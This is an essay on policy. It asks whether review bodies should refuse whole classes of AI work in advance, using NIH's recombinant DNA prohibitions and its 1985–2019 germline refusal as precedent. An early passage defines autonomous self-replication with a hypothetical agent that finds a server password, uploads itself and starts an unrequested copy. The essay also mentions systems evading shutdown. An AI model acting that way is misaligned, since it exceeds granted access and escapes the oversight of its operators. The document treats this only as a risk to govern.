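# Standing categorical refusals as a governance tool for specific AI capabilities

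## What it means to refuse a class of experiments in advance

In 1985 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a panel that advised the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that it would "not, at present, entertain proposals for germ-line alterations", meaning genetic changes that a patient's descendants could inherit. The policy applied to all such proposals regardless of their merits, and it lasted, with small changes of wording, until 2019 (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021, *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*). It is an example of a standing categorical refusal, which is a review body's announced policy of not considering any proposal in a defined class, in force until the body changes it.

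Artificial intelligence has revived interest in how geneticists slowed their work for safety. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked whether AI leaders could do the same, given the collective action problem that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. A month earlier, as heads of government issued their own call to control AI, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged states to limit one line of work, recursive self-improvement, "until it can be done safely". Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called for immediate limits on it, and Ban RSI's *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* calls for an outright ban.

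### Germline changes and the two AI capabilities

Most cells in the body, such as blood, muscle and liver cells, are somatic. The patient's descendants do not inherit a genetic change in these cells. The RAC gave the example of a treatment in which doctors remove a patient's bone marrow cells, put a working gene into them and return them to the body. A germline change is one in eggs, sperm or early embryos, and descendants can inherit it. If a clinician corrected the same gene in a newly fertilized egg, the child would carry the correction throughout the body, including in eggs or sperm, and could pass it on.

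Autonomous self-replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers without human approval. An AI agent given a programming job would be self-replicating if it found the password to a rented server, uploaded its own files there and started a second copy that nobody asked for. It is not self-replication when an engineer starts a thousand copies of a model on the company's machines, because the engineer has approved the copying. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues listed self-replication first among possible red lines, or absolute limits on what AI systems may do. They worried that copying undermines human control and can amplify harm, especially if the system evades attempts to shut it down. They added that listing a limit did not mean they favored writing it into regulation.

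Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model might think up a better training method, write the code, run the experiments and train a successor, which would repeat the process with better ideas. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than itself.

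Companies have already moved some way toward recursive self-improvement, though how far is disputed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged. In November the evaluation organization METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with coding. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites both figures but still calls the concept speculative and asks what the "self" in it is.

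### Four tools that resemble a refusal

The ordinary alternative is case-by-case review, in which a body weighs each proposal's risks and benefits and may approve it. NIH (2024) still reviews some experiments this way. For example, scientists need approval to give a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire in nature, if the change could make a disease harder to control. They must send NIH the details, wait while NIH publishes the proposal for at least 15 days of public comment, and then get approval from both the NIH director and a local biosafety committee. Reviewers are to consider, among other things, whether the microbe would resist the main drug available to children or pregnant women. They may well reject the proposal, but their decision would apply only to that microbe and that drug.

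A moratorium is a voluntary or imposed halt to a kind of work that its makers expect to end on a set date or when certain conditions are met. In July 1974 a committee appointed by the US National Academy of Sciences called on scientists to suspend a large category of gene-splicing experiments until leaders in the field could plan a way forward. They met to do so the following February, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. A moratorium differs from a standing refusal mainly in what happens if everyone loses interest. A moratorium with an end date expires, while a standing refusal stays in force.

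A statutory ban comes from a legislature and binds everyone within its jurisdiction, whether or not they would have asked permission. Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, planned one for AI in September 2026. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), the bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary, so it would be both a statutory ban and a moratorium.

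Lastly, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can promise to stop if its models reach some threshold of ability. The company is then both applicant and reviewer. The signatories of the AI Safety Connect statement objected that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported a slightly broader proposal from Anthropic, which wants AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors, though the companies would still be restraining themselves.

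A standing refusal to consider a class of experiments can stop them only if a prior rule requires people to ask first. Under the guidelines in force in 2016, no one could enroll a patient in a gene transfer study until NIH had completed its registration process (NIH, 2016), and a proposal that NIH would not consider could hardly get through registration. The US National Academies published slides stating that the guidelines "effectively prohibit germline gene transfer". NIH also has categories of experiment where a researcher need only notify the local committee when starting work, and a refusal to consider proposals there would have stopped nothing.

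### The five parts of a refusal

Every standing categorical refusal has five parts, which can differ in strength: the definition of the class, the body that refuses, the people who need its approval, the penalty for going ahead anyway, and the way the refusal can be lifted.

Refusing a class of experiments in advance requires defining the class. NIH defined germline alteration by intent, as a "specific attempt" to introduce genetic changes into reproductive cells in order to change what offspring inherit. Walters and colleagues point out that the refusal therefore did not rule out a somatic treatment that happened to alter a patient's eggs or sperm as a side effect. An honest applicant can apply such a definition easily enough, but it would suit self-replicating AI badly, because a rule based on the developer's intent would not cover an agent that copies itself when nobody meant it to. Recursive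 self-improvement is hard to define for a different reason, since programmers use AI to build AI every day. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

The body that refuses may be an advisory committee, a funding agency, a regulator or, in principle, an international authority. The RAC could only advise, and by 2016 the published refusal was in NIH's own name. The AI Safety Connect signatories want governments to create an independent authority that would make AI developers show that their most capable systems, including those used only in-house, meet safety requirements.

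Often, far fewer people need the body's approval than could do the work. NIH's rules on gene transfer covered research at, or sponsored by, any institution that received NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. NIH encouraged everyone else to follow them. A private clinic with no such support could run a refused experiment without breaking the rules.

That limit follows from the penalty. NIH relied on funding leverage, the power to enforce a rule by making grants depend on it. This gave it considerable power over universities but none over people with no grant to lose. The alternative is binding approval, which makes the work unlawful without permission, whoever pays for it. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and the other contributors similarly distinguish rules that act before the event, such as licensing, from those that act afterward, such as fines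 and liability. They doubt that punishment afterward is enough where the stakes are high. That seems right for irreversible harm, since a fine may deter it but cannot repair it.

A single NIH document provided for lifting refusals in two ways. The words "at present" in the germline sentence signaled that the policy might change, but NIH didn't specify what would change it. NIH also put off gene transfer into fetuses in the womb, but there it listed what it wanted first: more studies of how well the gene carriers reached their target cells, where else in the body they went and how toxic they were; a better understanding of how the immune and nervous systems develop; and a demonstrable advantage in treating before birth. Once researchers met those criteria, NIH would be willing to consider well-reasoned trials.

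Published conditions give scientists something to work toward. They also commit the body, at least morally, to lifting the refusal when the data arrive, which is awkward if the objection was never only about data. A refusal can end a third way, without anyone deciding that the class has become acceptable. NIH (2019) stopped RAC review of individual gene transfer protocols, saying that it duplicated the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. Ending the review also removed the germline sentence, which was part of that process.

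### Why refuse a whole class

The case for refusing a class of experiments in advance begins with irreversible harm. If a careful committee wrongly approves one in a hundred dangerous proposals, the chance that it approves at least one after reviewing a hundred of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With most research this is tolerable, because the committee finds out and corrects the mistake. But by then an inherited genetic change may have reached people who never consented, and an AI system that has copied itself onto unknown machines may be impossible to recall. The argument depends on the harm being irreversible, and it weakens if dangerous proposals are rare or if reviewers can spot them reliably.

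Reviewers also face pressure from each proposal's advocates, perhaps a family with a sick child or a company with a great deal of money at stake, while the people who might suffer from a bad precedent are absent. Each approval then becomes an argument for the next. A body that has refused the whole class in advance need not reargue the question for every proposal. The METR assessment of Anthropic suggests how one-sided case-by-case judgment could be in AI. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and, according to Salvaggio, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, on the ground that publication might help competitors.

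Outsiders can check a categorical line more easily than a balance of risks and benefits. A journalist or a rival laboratory only has to show that a project falls within the class. This works when the class is clear. Russell and colleagues look for three properties in a red line, the first of which is that the behavior should be well defined and measurable. Violations should also be obviously unacceptable, and the line should hold everywhere. They acknowledge that not every item on their list meets this standard. For instance, what counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends.

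The last argument is that refusing one kind of work outright can protect related work that is permitted. This is less obvious, but it may have mattered most in 1985. Walters and colleagues write that the drafters wanted a "safe haven" for somatic gene therapy, at a time when activists and some religious leaders were raising alarms about genetic engineering in general. By stating that their guidelines covered only treatments whose genetic changes would not pass to the patient's children, the drafters could defend those treatments on their own merits. LeRoy Walters sat on the working group that wrote the guidelines, so this is a participant's account of the group's motives. It does fit the guidelines' wording, in which the refusal and the offer to consider somatic proposals appear in the same sentence.

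### Why not

A class of experiments defined in advance will include some that nobody considered when defining it. Since 2016, a condition in US spending laws has barred the FDA from even acknowledging an application to make heritable genetic changes in people. Legislators were targeting edited embryos, but the condition also blocked mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, and the technique uses a donor's healthy mitochondria so that a woman at risk of passing on a mitochondrial disease can have a genetically related child. A reviewer judging case by case could have distinguished this from embryo editing. Under a categorical refusal, nobody can argue for that distinction, and the families who lose out are hard to count because no trial ever starts.

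Refusal also slows learning about the risk itself. When the RAC reviewed somatic trials in public, researchers could discuss the serious adverse events that occurred in several of them. Experiments that nobody may propose can't produce that kind of discussion. How much learning is lost depends on what the refusal covers. NIH's refusal applied to people, and its current guidelines routinely set containment levels for animals with altered germlines, so much of the biology can still be studied. An AI rule could make a similar allowance. Developers and outside evaluators test whether models can copy themselves, and a ban on all work involving self-replication would stop those tests too.

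Another objection concerns who draws the line. Blue and Hogan (2024) criticize applying to AI the model set at Asilomar, the California conference center where gene-splicing scientists met in 1975. They see the same pattern in the work of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy organization, which held an invitation-only conference, issued a set of principles, and then called for a pause while experts write the rules. The objection is stronger against a standing refusal than against a pause, since experts who define a class narrowly can determine for decades what the public gets to debate. The RAC at least published its draft guidelines for comment and included lawyers and ethicists in the group that wrote them.

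Finally, the work may move elsewhere. In 1980 Martin Cline, a clinician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave genetically modified cells to two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. The case shows that a national review system can do little to stop a scientist determined to work abroad. It isn't evidence that refusals drive research abroad, because it involved somatic treatment and came five years before the germline refusal. Scientists who do leave to escape a refusal may also end up where oversight is weaker, in which case the refusing country loses the benefits of the research but still bears some of the risk. For AI developers, this possibility worsens the problem Fountain described, because each has less reason to accept a refusal if it expects a competitor outside the reviewer's jurisdiction to continue the work.

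## The experiments NIH prohibited in 1976 and the grants behind the rules

NIH began refusing whole classes of recombinant DNA experiments in 1976, nine years before the RAC's germline policy. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources and putting the result into a living cell that copies it.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, traces the alarm to one student project. In 1970 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, suggested splicing DNA from SV40, a monkey virus known to cause tumors, into bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the idea at a summer course. It worried Robert Pollack, an instructor there, and he telephoned Berg to talk him out of it. Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 new methods had made splicing far easier, and biologists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy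 of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy put Berg in charge of the inquiry.

The result was the moratorium of July 1974. In a letter to *Science*, Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to write safety rules, and NIH created the RAC that October. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), some scientists disagreed with the moratorium, but all of them observed it.

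About 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at Asilomar the following February. They agreed to end the moratorium and let most work resume under containment matched to its estimated danger. They advised against a few experiments for the time being. The RAC met immediately afterward and proposed the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules. It then spent the rest of 1975 writing its own rules, at one point voting item by item among three drafts. Most of the scientists who wrote to criticize an early version thought it was too lax.

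NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, released the final guidelines on June 23, 1976, and the Federal Register published them on July 7. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) sorted permitted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary open bench to a sealed building with air locks and showers. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that they had no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside the laboratory. NIH had considered judging each project before funding it, without general rules, but it chose to set rules for classes of experiments and prohibited some of those classes.

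### The six prohibited classes

NIH told scientists not to begin six kinds of experiment "at the present time". The RAC later qualified its germline policy in much the same way.

| Prohibited in 1976 | Reason |
|---|---|
| Using DNA from microbes rated above low risk, from moderate-risk cancer viruses, or from cells infected with either | The product might be more dangerous than its most dangerous ingredient |
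| Transferring genes for potent toxins, including snake and insect venoms | The cell that received the gene might make the toxin |
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could compromise treatment | Doctors and veterinarians might lose a drug that controls the disease |
| Making plant pathogens more virulent and able to infect more hosts | An escaped strain might damage crops |
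| Releasing any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment | Scientists knew too little about the effects, and no such organism yet offered an agreed benefit |
| Growing more than 10 liters of culture with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products | The chance of escape rises with the volume |

These classes were narrower than they look. Some commentators wanted NIH to prohibit any experiment that increased resistance to any antibiotic, but geneticists routinely use resistance genes as markers to tell which bacteria have taken up new DNA. NIH kept the exception for resistance that bacteria can acquire naturally. *E. coli*, the gut bacterium used in most of the experiments, can naturally become resistant to every antibiotic known to act against it, so this prohibition did not apply to it.

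Fredrickson was stricter than his advisers on deliberate release. The RAC's draft would have allowed release once controlled tests left no reasonable doubt of safety. One RAC member, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss, thought this too vague and asked for specific tests and a review beforehand. Fredrickson prohibited release altogether, but said NIH might reconsider once there was evidence that the benefits of such organisms, particularly in agriculture, were about to be realized. That is an odd condition for a safety rule because it depends on the organisms' usefulness, though he added that NIH would also have to consider the environmental impact.

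### Relaxing the rules

The prohibitions were absolute for two and a half years. In a revision published on December 22, 1978, NIH let its director make exceptions, with the RAC's advice and after public notice. NIH amended the guidelines four more times by November 1980, according to the list of Federal Register notices in the Grant Appeals Board's *GAB Decision 340* (1982). In April 1982 it dropped the list of prohibitions. Scientists could then apply to clone genes for the most potent toxins, transfer worrying drug resistance or release a modified organism, and the RAC would review each proposal.

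The original fear was that altered *E. coli* would escape and spread among people. But NIH already knew in 1976 that the laboratory strain, K-12, does not usually colonize the human bowel, even in large doses. NIH also expected foreign genes to handicap a microbe. It calculated that a strain growing 10 percent more slowly than its natural competitor would fall from 90 percent of a population to one in a million in about 200 generations, perhaps little more than a week.

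Researchers then tested the risks. In 1977 a University of Washington group reported that pBR322, a ring of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, was safer in weakened strains than any alternative available at the time. NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other researchers showed that different species exchange genes in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed.

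Cook-Deegan writes that early successes also shifted some attention from possible risks to obvious benefits. One came in May 1977, when scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announced that they had cloned the rat insulin gene. The RAC's evidence of safety mainly concerned one risk, the accidental escape of feeble laboratory bacteria. It could learn little from tests of K-12 about what a hardier microbe would do in a field.

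NIH had critics on both sides. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind and voted against the organizers' document at Asilomar. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who sat on the committee that wrote the NIH rules, called the dangers imaginary. The most persistent critic on the other side was the Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin. It sued to make NIH prepare a new environmental impact statement for the revised guidelines and lost in 1989 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen*, 1989). The judge found that new work, including the cloning of cancer genes, had not increased the environmental risks beyond those NIH had already addressed. The court only had to decide whether NIH had been unreasonable, so its ruling is weak evidence that NIH was right.

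### The ice-minus bacteria

Rifkin's group had more success opposing deliberate release. *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, contributes to frost damage in many crops by making a protein around which ice forms. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant pathologists at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein. They hoped the altered "ice-minus" strain, sprayed on potato plants, would occupy the leaves and keep the ordinary strain off.

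They asked NIH for permission in 1982. The RAC was divided at first, and NIH held the proposal back, but in April 1983 the RAC unanimously recommended a revised version and NIH approved it. The treatment would work only if the altered strain survived and displaced its relatives, at least for a while, so the usual safety argument, that altered bacteria lose out to natural ones, offered little reassurance.

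In September 1983 three environmental groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major decisions. According to *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), the scientists planned to treat a row of potatoes in northern California on about May 25, 1984, the most imminent of three releases that NIH had approved. A week before that date, the district court stopped the experiment and barred NIH from approving any others.

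In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the first order and lifted the second. The judges held that NIH had not shown "the rigorous attention to environmental concerns demanded by law", so the potato test had to wait for a proper environmental assessment. They thought it too early to halt every other release, but warned that they would do so if NIH was equally careless again. NIH had been able to prohibit release in 1976 on the ground that too little was known, but to approve even one row of potatoes it needed more ecological analysis than it had produced.

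The suit could delay the Berkeley scientists because they, unlike companies, needed NIH's approval. In June 1984 the trade publication Pink Sheet reported a ruling that NIH could review companies' proposals but had no duty to. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated companies instead by treating ice-minus as a pesticide, which made its permit a legal requirement. It issued a permit to Advanced Genetic Sciences, and the courts upheld it in March 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Later that month the EPA suspended the permit and fined the company after learning that the company's staff had already injected the bacteria into trees on their roof. In April 1987, eleven years after the prohibition, the company sprayed strawberry plants in the first lawful outdoor test of these bacteria. Lindow's team treated its potatoes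 a few days later.

### What NIH could take away

The penalty for breaking the 1976 guidelines was the loss of NIH research money. At first the rules covered only NIH-funded research, but by 1980 they covered all recombinant DNA work at a grantee institution, so a scientist could not avoid them by using other money for an experiment. The institution had reason to watch its staff because it had to certify their facilities and training to NIH each year.

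NIH could apply this pressure before proving a violation. An environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for Thomas's experiments at Harvard, and NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated. The problem turned out to be missing paperwork. Thomas had followed the rules in the laboratory, although he had complained about them publicly.

The scientists who cloned the insulin gene at UCSF faced lighter consequences. They first used the carrier pBR322, which the RAC had provisionally approved but the director had not yet certified. The violation began with a misunderstanding over the telephone. After the laboratory confirmed that it had broken the rules, a researcher destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was technically inferior and less safe. A reporter at *Science* made the violation public six months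 later, and NIH took no further action. A federal judge in a later patent case cast doubt on how thorough the investigations had been. NIH relied heavily on laboratories to report their own violations, but laboratories racing to clone a valuable gene had good reason not to report them.

Companies had no NIH grants to lose. Fredrickson met industry representatives three weeks before releasing the guidelines and said he hoped everyone would adopt them voluntarily. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded scientists did follow them, at first because they were worried about the hazards and later because a scandal could have turned the public against the whole field. They also had to think about Congress, whose members introduced sixteen bills within a few years to regulate the research. NIH's rules looked mild by comparison.

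Some cities did legislate. On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do recombinant DNA research at all. After months of meetings, the city passed an ordinance in February 1977 that went further than NIH's guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes from this history that scientists' self-policing was a small part of how the country governed the research. It also notes that Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, which is some evidence that strict local rules don't necessarily drive research away.

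### Martin Cline

The best test of the sanction came in 1980, when Cline, who headed a division of UCLA's medical school, broke the rules by putting genes into people without first asking for approval. NIH's 1976 list of prohibited experiments did not mention this kind of work.

In May 1979 he asked the university's human-subjects committee to let him treat patients with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. He had put genes into the marrow cells of mice, where they worked weakly and briefly. To get even that result, he had destroyed the animals' own marrow with radiation and given them a drug that killed cells lacking the new genes. He did not plan to do either in people. Four outside experts told the committee that the trial was premature.

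In July 1980, Cline treated two patients without waiting for UCLA's committee to decide on his proposal, which it rejected that same month. The patients, a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy, had beta thalassemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. He removed some of their cells, mixed them with DNA that included a working gene, irradiated the patients' legs to make room in the marrow, and returned the cells. He had assured the Israeli reviewers and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it anyway. He later said that it was more likely to work and added no risk. In Italy, he had only the spoken approval of one division head.

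After rumors reached NIH, an ethicist there telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. JTA's *Experiment in Genetic Engineering* reported that Israel's Health Ministry had not known about the case until then, and that its acting head defended the procedure as an attempt to cure a dangerous illness, not an experiment to alter a person's genetic traits. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as division chief during its investigation. He later resigned the post.

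An NIH committee found in May 1981 that Cline had violated both the recombinant DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human research. In January 1982, eighteen months after the treatments, NIH told UCLA that it was withholding $162,283, the continuation of a grant for putting genes into mouse blood cells. That grant had not paid for the treatments abroad. Cline had used other university funds for them, although NIH had supported the early stages of the work. NIH also attached conditions to his remaining grants, required him to get its approval before starting any new research on people, and sent the committee's report to those reviewing his later applications. He appealed, arguing that the punishment was too harsh, and lost.

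Cook-Deegan says that Cline lost several grants, but according to the Grant Appeals Board, NIH withheld only one and placed conditions on the others. Either way, the damage to his reputation probably hurt him more than the loss of money. Cook-Deegan considers this fitting for someone who may have acted to enhance his reputation. He thinks nearly all molecular biologists would recognize Cline's name even years later, and such notoriety must have deterred some people.

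Withholding grants could not help the two patients. Cline had already exposed them to radiation that had no chance of helping unless the new cells took hold, and the experiment was too poorly designed to teach anyone much about safety. Both patients later benefited from drugs that remove excess iron and lived for more than a decade. The change was at least somatic, but if Cline had made a germline change, NIH could still only have withheld the same grants.

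### Did the refusals fail?

One can read this history as a failure, because NIH abandoned all six prohibitions within six years while the scientists it funded were competing to use the technology. Once the director could make exceptions, scientists only had to show that individual experiments were safe, one after another, and not that a whole class was. A standing refusal is meant to prevent this kind of erosion.

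The other reading, that the refusals worked as a pause, fits the laboratory experiments better. NIH said in 1976 that nobody knew whether the hazards were real. Researchers then ran tests, most of the results were reassuring, and NIH loosened the rules in stages. Cook-Deegan calls this a remarkable success and notes that the feared biohazards have not proved substantial. Keeping the prohibitions would have delayed useful research to avoid a danger that NIH's own evidence suggested was small.

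Still, this was an easy test of NIH's refusals, because the evidence and the scientists' ambitions both favored relaxing them. We can't tell from the years after 1976 whether NIH would have kept refusing during the race to clone insulin if the results had been alarming or merely unclear. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if they had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect.

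The pause worked less well for deliberate release, where NIH began making exceptions before it had a sound way of judging them, and the courts and the EPA had to provide the missing scrutiny. That dispute was still about what the bacteria would do, which a field test could help answer. But by 1985, when the RAC declined to consider germline changes, many of the objections were moral, and experiments could not settle them.

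## The RAC's refusal to consider germline changes, 1985 to 2019

By 1982 laboratory research with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, and the RAC was running short of work. That year a presidential commission suggested that it review proposals to put DNA into people. The commission's report, *Splicing Life*, argued that somatic gene therapy was nothing to fear. In June 1983 Rifkin's organization published a letter opposing the engineering of human germline cells, signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians and a handful of scientists. Senator Mark Hatfield entered it in the Congressional Record. After a three-hour conversation with leading geneticists, Hatfield thought it likely that scientists would soon be able to remove and replace genes in sex cells.

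The RAC took on the reviews, and in 1984 a working group of 15 scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and policy experts began writing guidance for applicants, called the "Points to Consider". It eventually contained more than 100 questions about a proposed trial's science and ethics, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). In November 1984 the members added the words "somatic cell" to the draft's title. This suggested that germline work was unwelcome but left unclear how the RAC would handle a germline proposal.

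### Drafting the refusal

On April 1, 1985, the working group met to discuss 15 public comments, most of them about minor technical points. It still had not decided whether to make a formal statement about the germline. According to Walters and colleagues, members Susan Gottesman (a National Cancer Institute scientist), James Childress (an ethicist), and Alexander Capron (a lawyer) wrote one during the lunch break. That afternoon the group accepted changes from W. French Anderson, a gene therapy researcher at NIH. Members revised the wording again before the RAC approved the statement on May 3, and NIH published it in August.

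| Version | What the RAC would not consider | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch, April 1, 1985 | "intentional germ-line treatments" | The RAC would "review and approve" somatic proposals that satisfied the guidance |
| Afternoon, April 1, 1985 | "germ-line treatments" | The RAC would only "consider for approval" somatic proposals |
| RAC approval, May 3, 1985 | "germ-line alterations" | The drafters added a definition based on a "specific attempt" to change reproductive cells |
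| RAC revision, October 1989 | "germ-line alterations" | The refusal moved to the start of the paragraph |

Every version included the words "at present", which allowed the RAC to change the policy later but did not require it to reconsider at any particular time. The RAC revised the guidance in 1986 and 1989 and kept the policy both times.

Walters and colleagues give no reason for the change from "treatments" to "alterations", but it made the refusal harder to argue with. Refusing to consider treatments sounds like withholding medicine from patients. The earlier wording might also have left an opening for someone who wanted to enhance a healthy child. "Alterations" covered any purpose and did not imply a benefit.

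Anderson's edit had removed the word "intentional". Read literally, his version could have ruled out any somatic trial with some chance of affecting a patient's eggs or sperm. The "specific attempt" definition added in May solved this by limiting the outright refusal to deliberate germline changes. The RAC reviewed the risk of accidental changes case by case. In its guidance, the RAC asked applicants for information that would help it judge whether a treatment might inadvertently reach reproductive cells, as NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1999) explains.

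Walters and colleagues also read the refusal as covering only DNA in the cell nucleus, not the small amount in mitochondria, because nobody in 1985 was yet discussing mitochondrial replacement. The text does not mention the nucleus, so this is an interpretation of what the drafters meant. A firmer reason for the same conclusion is that the refusal belonged to a set of rules about recombinant DNA, and moving natural mitochondria from one egg to another does not involve recombinant DNA.

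At least one part of the 1989 text changed over the next thirty years, although Walters and colleagues report that it stayed the same. *Thoughts on Gene Editing* (Collins, 2016), a presentation by the NIH director Francis Collins to a National Academies committee, quoted a version in which "the NIH", rather than the RAC and its subcommittee, would not entertain germline proposals. By then the RAC had lost its power to approve trials, so a refusal in its name alone would have carried less weight.

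### Protecting somatic gene therapy

The drafters wanted a safe haven for somatic treatment, but they also had to consider Congress. Some failed bills on recombinant DNA would have turned NIH's guidelines into regulations, applied them to private research and created a national commission to take over some of NIH's role. In the mid-1980s, several congressional leaders still favored a new agency for human genetics, and Walters and colleagues credit the RAC with preventing it.

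They credit the RAC's offer to review every somatic trial in public, not its refusal to review germline ones. The two probably worked together, since people could more easily trust NIH with gene therapy once it had ruled out the part that frightened them most. But avoiding a new regulator had a drawback, because the failed bills would have covered privately funded research, which NIH's rules still did not.

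Attacks on somatic work continued despite the refusal. In 1988 researchers asked to put a foreign gene into patients' cells as a marker for tracking the cells in the body. According to the Institute of Medicine, the researchers delayed their own approval by withholding safety data because they feared that disclosing it would spoil their chances of publication. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a memoir by one of the researchers, describes a different obstacle, the NIH director's insistence on unanimity after a split vote by the RAC. The RAC approved the trial that December by 13 votes to none, with one abstention.

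In January 1989, at a RAC meeting crowded with disabled people who supported him, Rifkin announced a lawsuit to stop the trial. He argued that the review had been inadequate and that the experiment would begin "the whole era of human genetic engineering". NIH settled the suit, and the researchers treated their first patient in May. The trial could not alter anyone's children, but Rifkin had treated it as the first step toward doing so. He delayed it by only a few months, and we can't tell how much stronger his case would have been if the RAC had also been willing to consider germline proposals.

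### The limits of NIH's authority

The "Points to Consider" became Appendix M of the NIH guidelines, so it bound the same grant-funded institutions as the rest of the guidelines. NIH never issued it as a federal regulation, and it did not override federal, state or local law. It did not prohibit privately funded germline work, though a company or clinic not bound by the guidelines could ask the RAC for a review.

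Other federal agencies and some private funders also required researchers to follow the rules. Companies often submitted their trials voluntarily, partly because they wanted to work with university hospitals that had NIH money. An NIH official told the Institute of Medicine in 2013 that very few gene transfer trials escaped initial RAC review.

Kahn (2009), in *Who's Afraid of the RAC?*, written while he was a member of the committee, argues that oversight through grants has another weakness. A government that declines to fund something may also lose control of it. His example is President George W. Bush's 2001 decision to limit federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, which also limited federal oversight of research on other lines. NIH's germline refusal partly avoided this problem because it applied to whole institutions.

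### How the RAC lost its power to approve trials

At first the RAC reviewed every human gene transfer trial at the institutions it covered, and the NIH director gave formal approval on its advice. By the early 1990s it was receiving many similar proposals, which the FDA and local committees were also reviewing. A national task force on AIDS drugs met in 1994 to look for obstacles to new treatments and recommended combining the NIH and FDA reviews.

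NIH and the FDA agreed on a compromise, set out in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1995). Researchers would send the same documents to both agencies at once, and the RAC would review a trial only if staff at either agency thought it necessary, for instance because it involved a new way of delivering genes or a new disease. NIH had considered sending applications only to the FDA, but worried about losing public access to trial data and prompt reports of harm to patients. The RAC voted 18 to 0 for the compromise.

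In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving approval of trials to the FDA, which already had legal authority over it. The proposal drew 71 written comments and met public resistance. NIH kept the committee but ended its role in approving individual trials in October 1997. The RAC could still discuss novel trials in public and make recommendations, and over the next two years it chose about one trial in ten for public discussion.

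The germline refusal stayed in the guidelines, although researchers now registered trials with NIH and no longer needed the RAC's approval. In 1999 NIH proposed that no one should start a trial until the RAC had finished reviewing it. By 2013 NIH required researchers at covered institutions to complete that review. The requirement gave the refusal some practical force again, but only the FDA could make a trial unlawful by withholding permission.

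### Babies born after cytoplasmic transfer

In the same years, private fertility clinics began making heritable genetic changes that NIH's rules did not cover. They used cytoplasmic transfer to treat women whose embryos developed poorly and repeatedly failed to implant. In this procedure, a doctor injects a little fluid from a donor's egg into the patient's egg, hoping to rejuvenate it. The fluid contains mitochondria, so the child may inherit DNA from the donor as well as from both parents. A daughter could pass the donor's DNA on to her own children.

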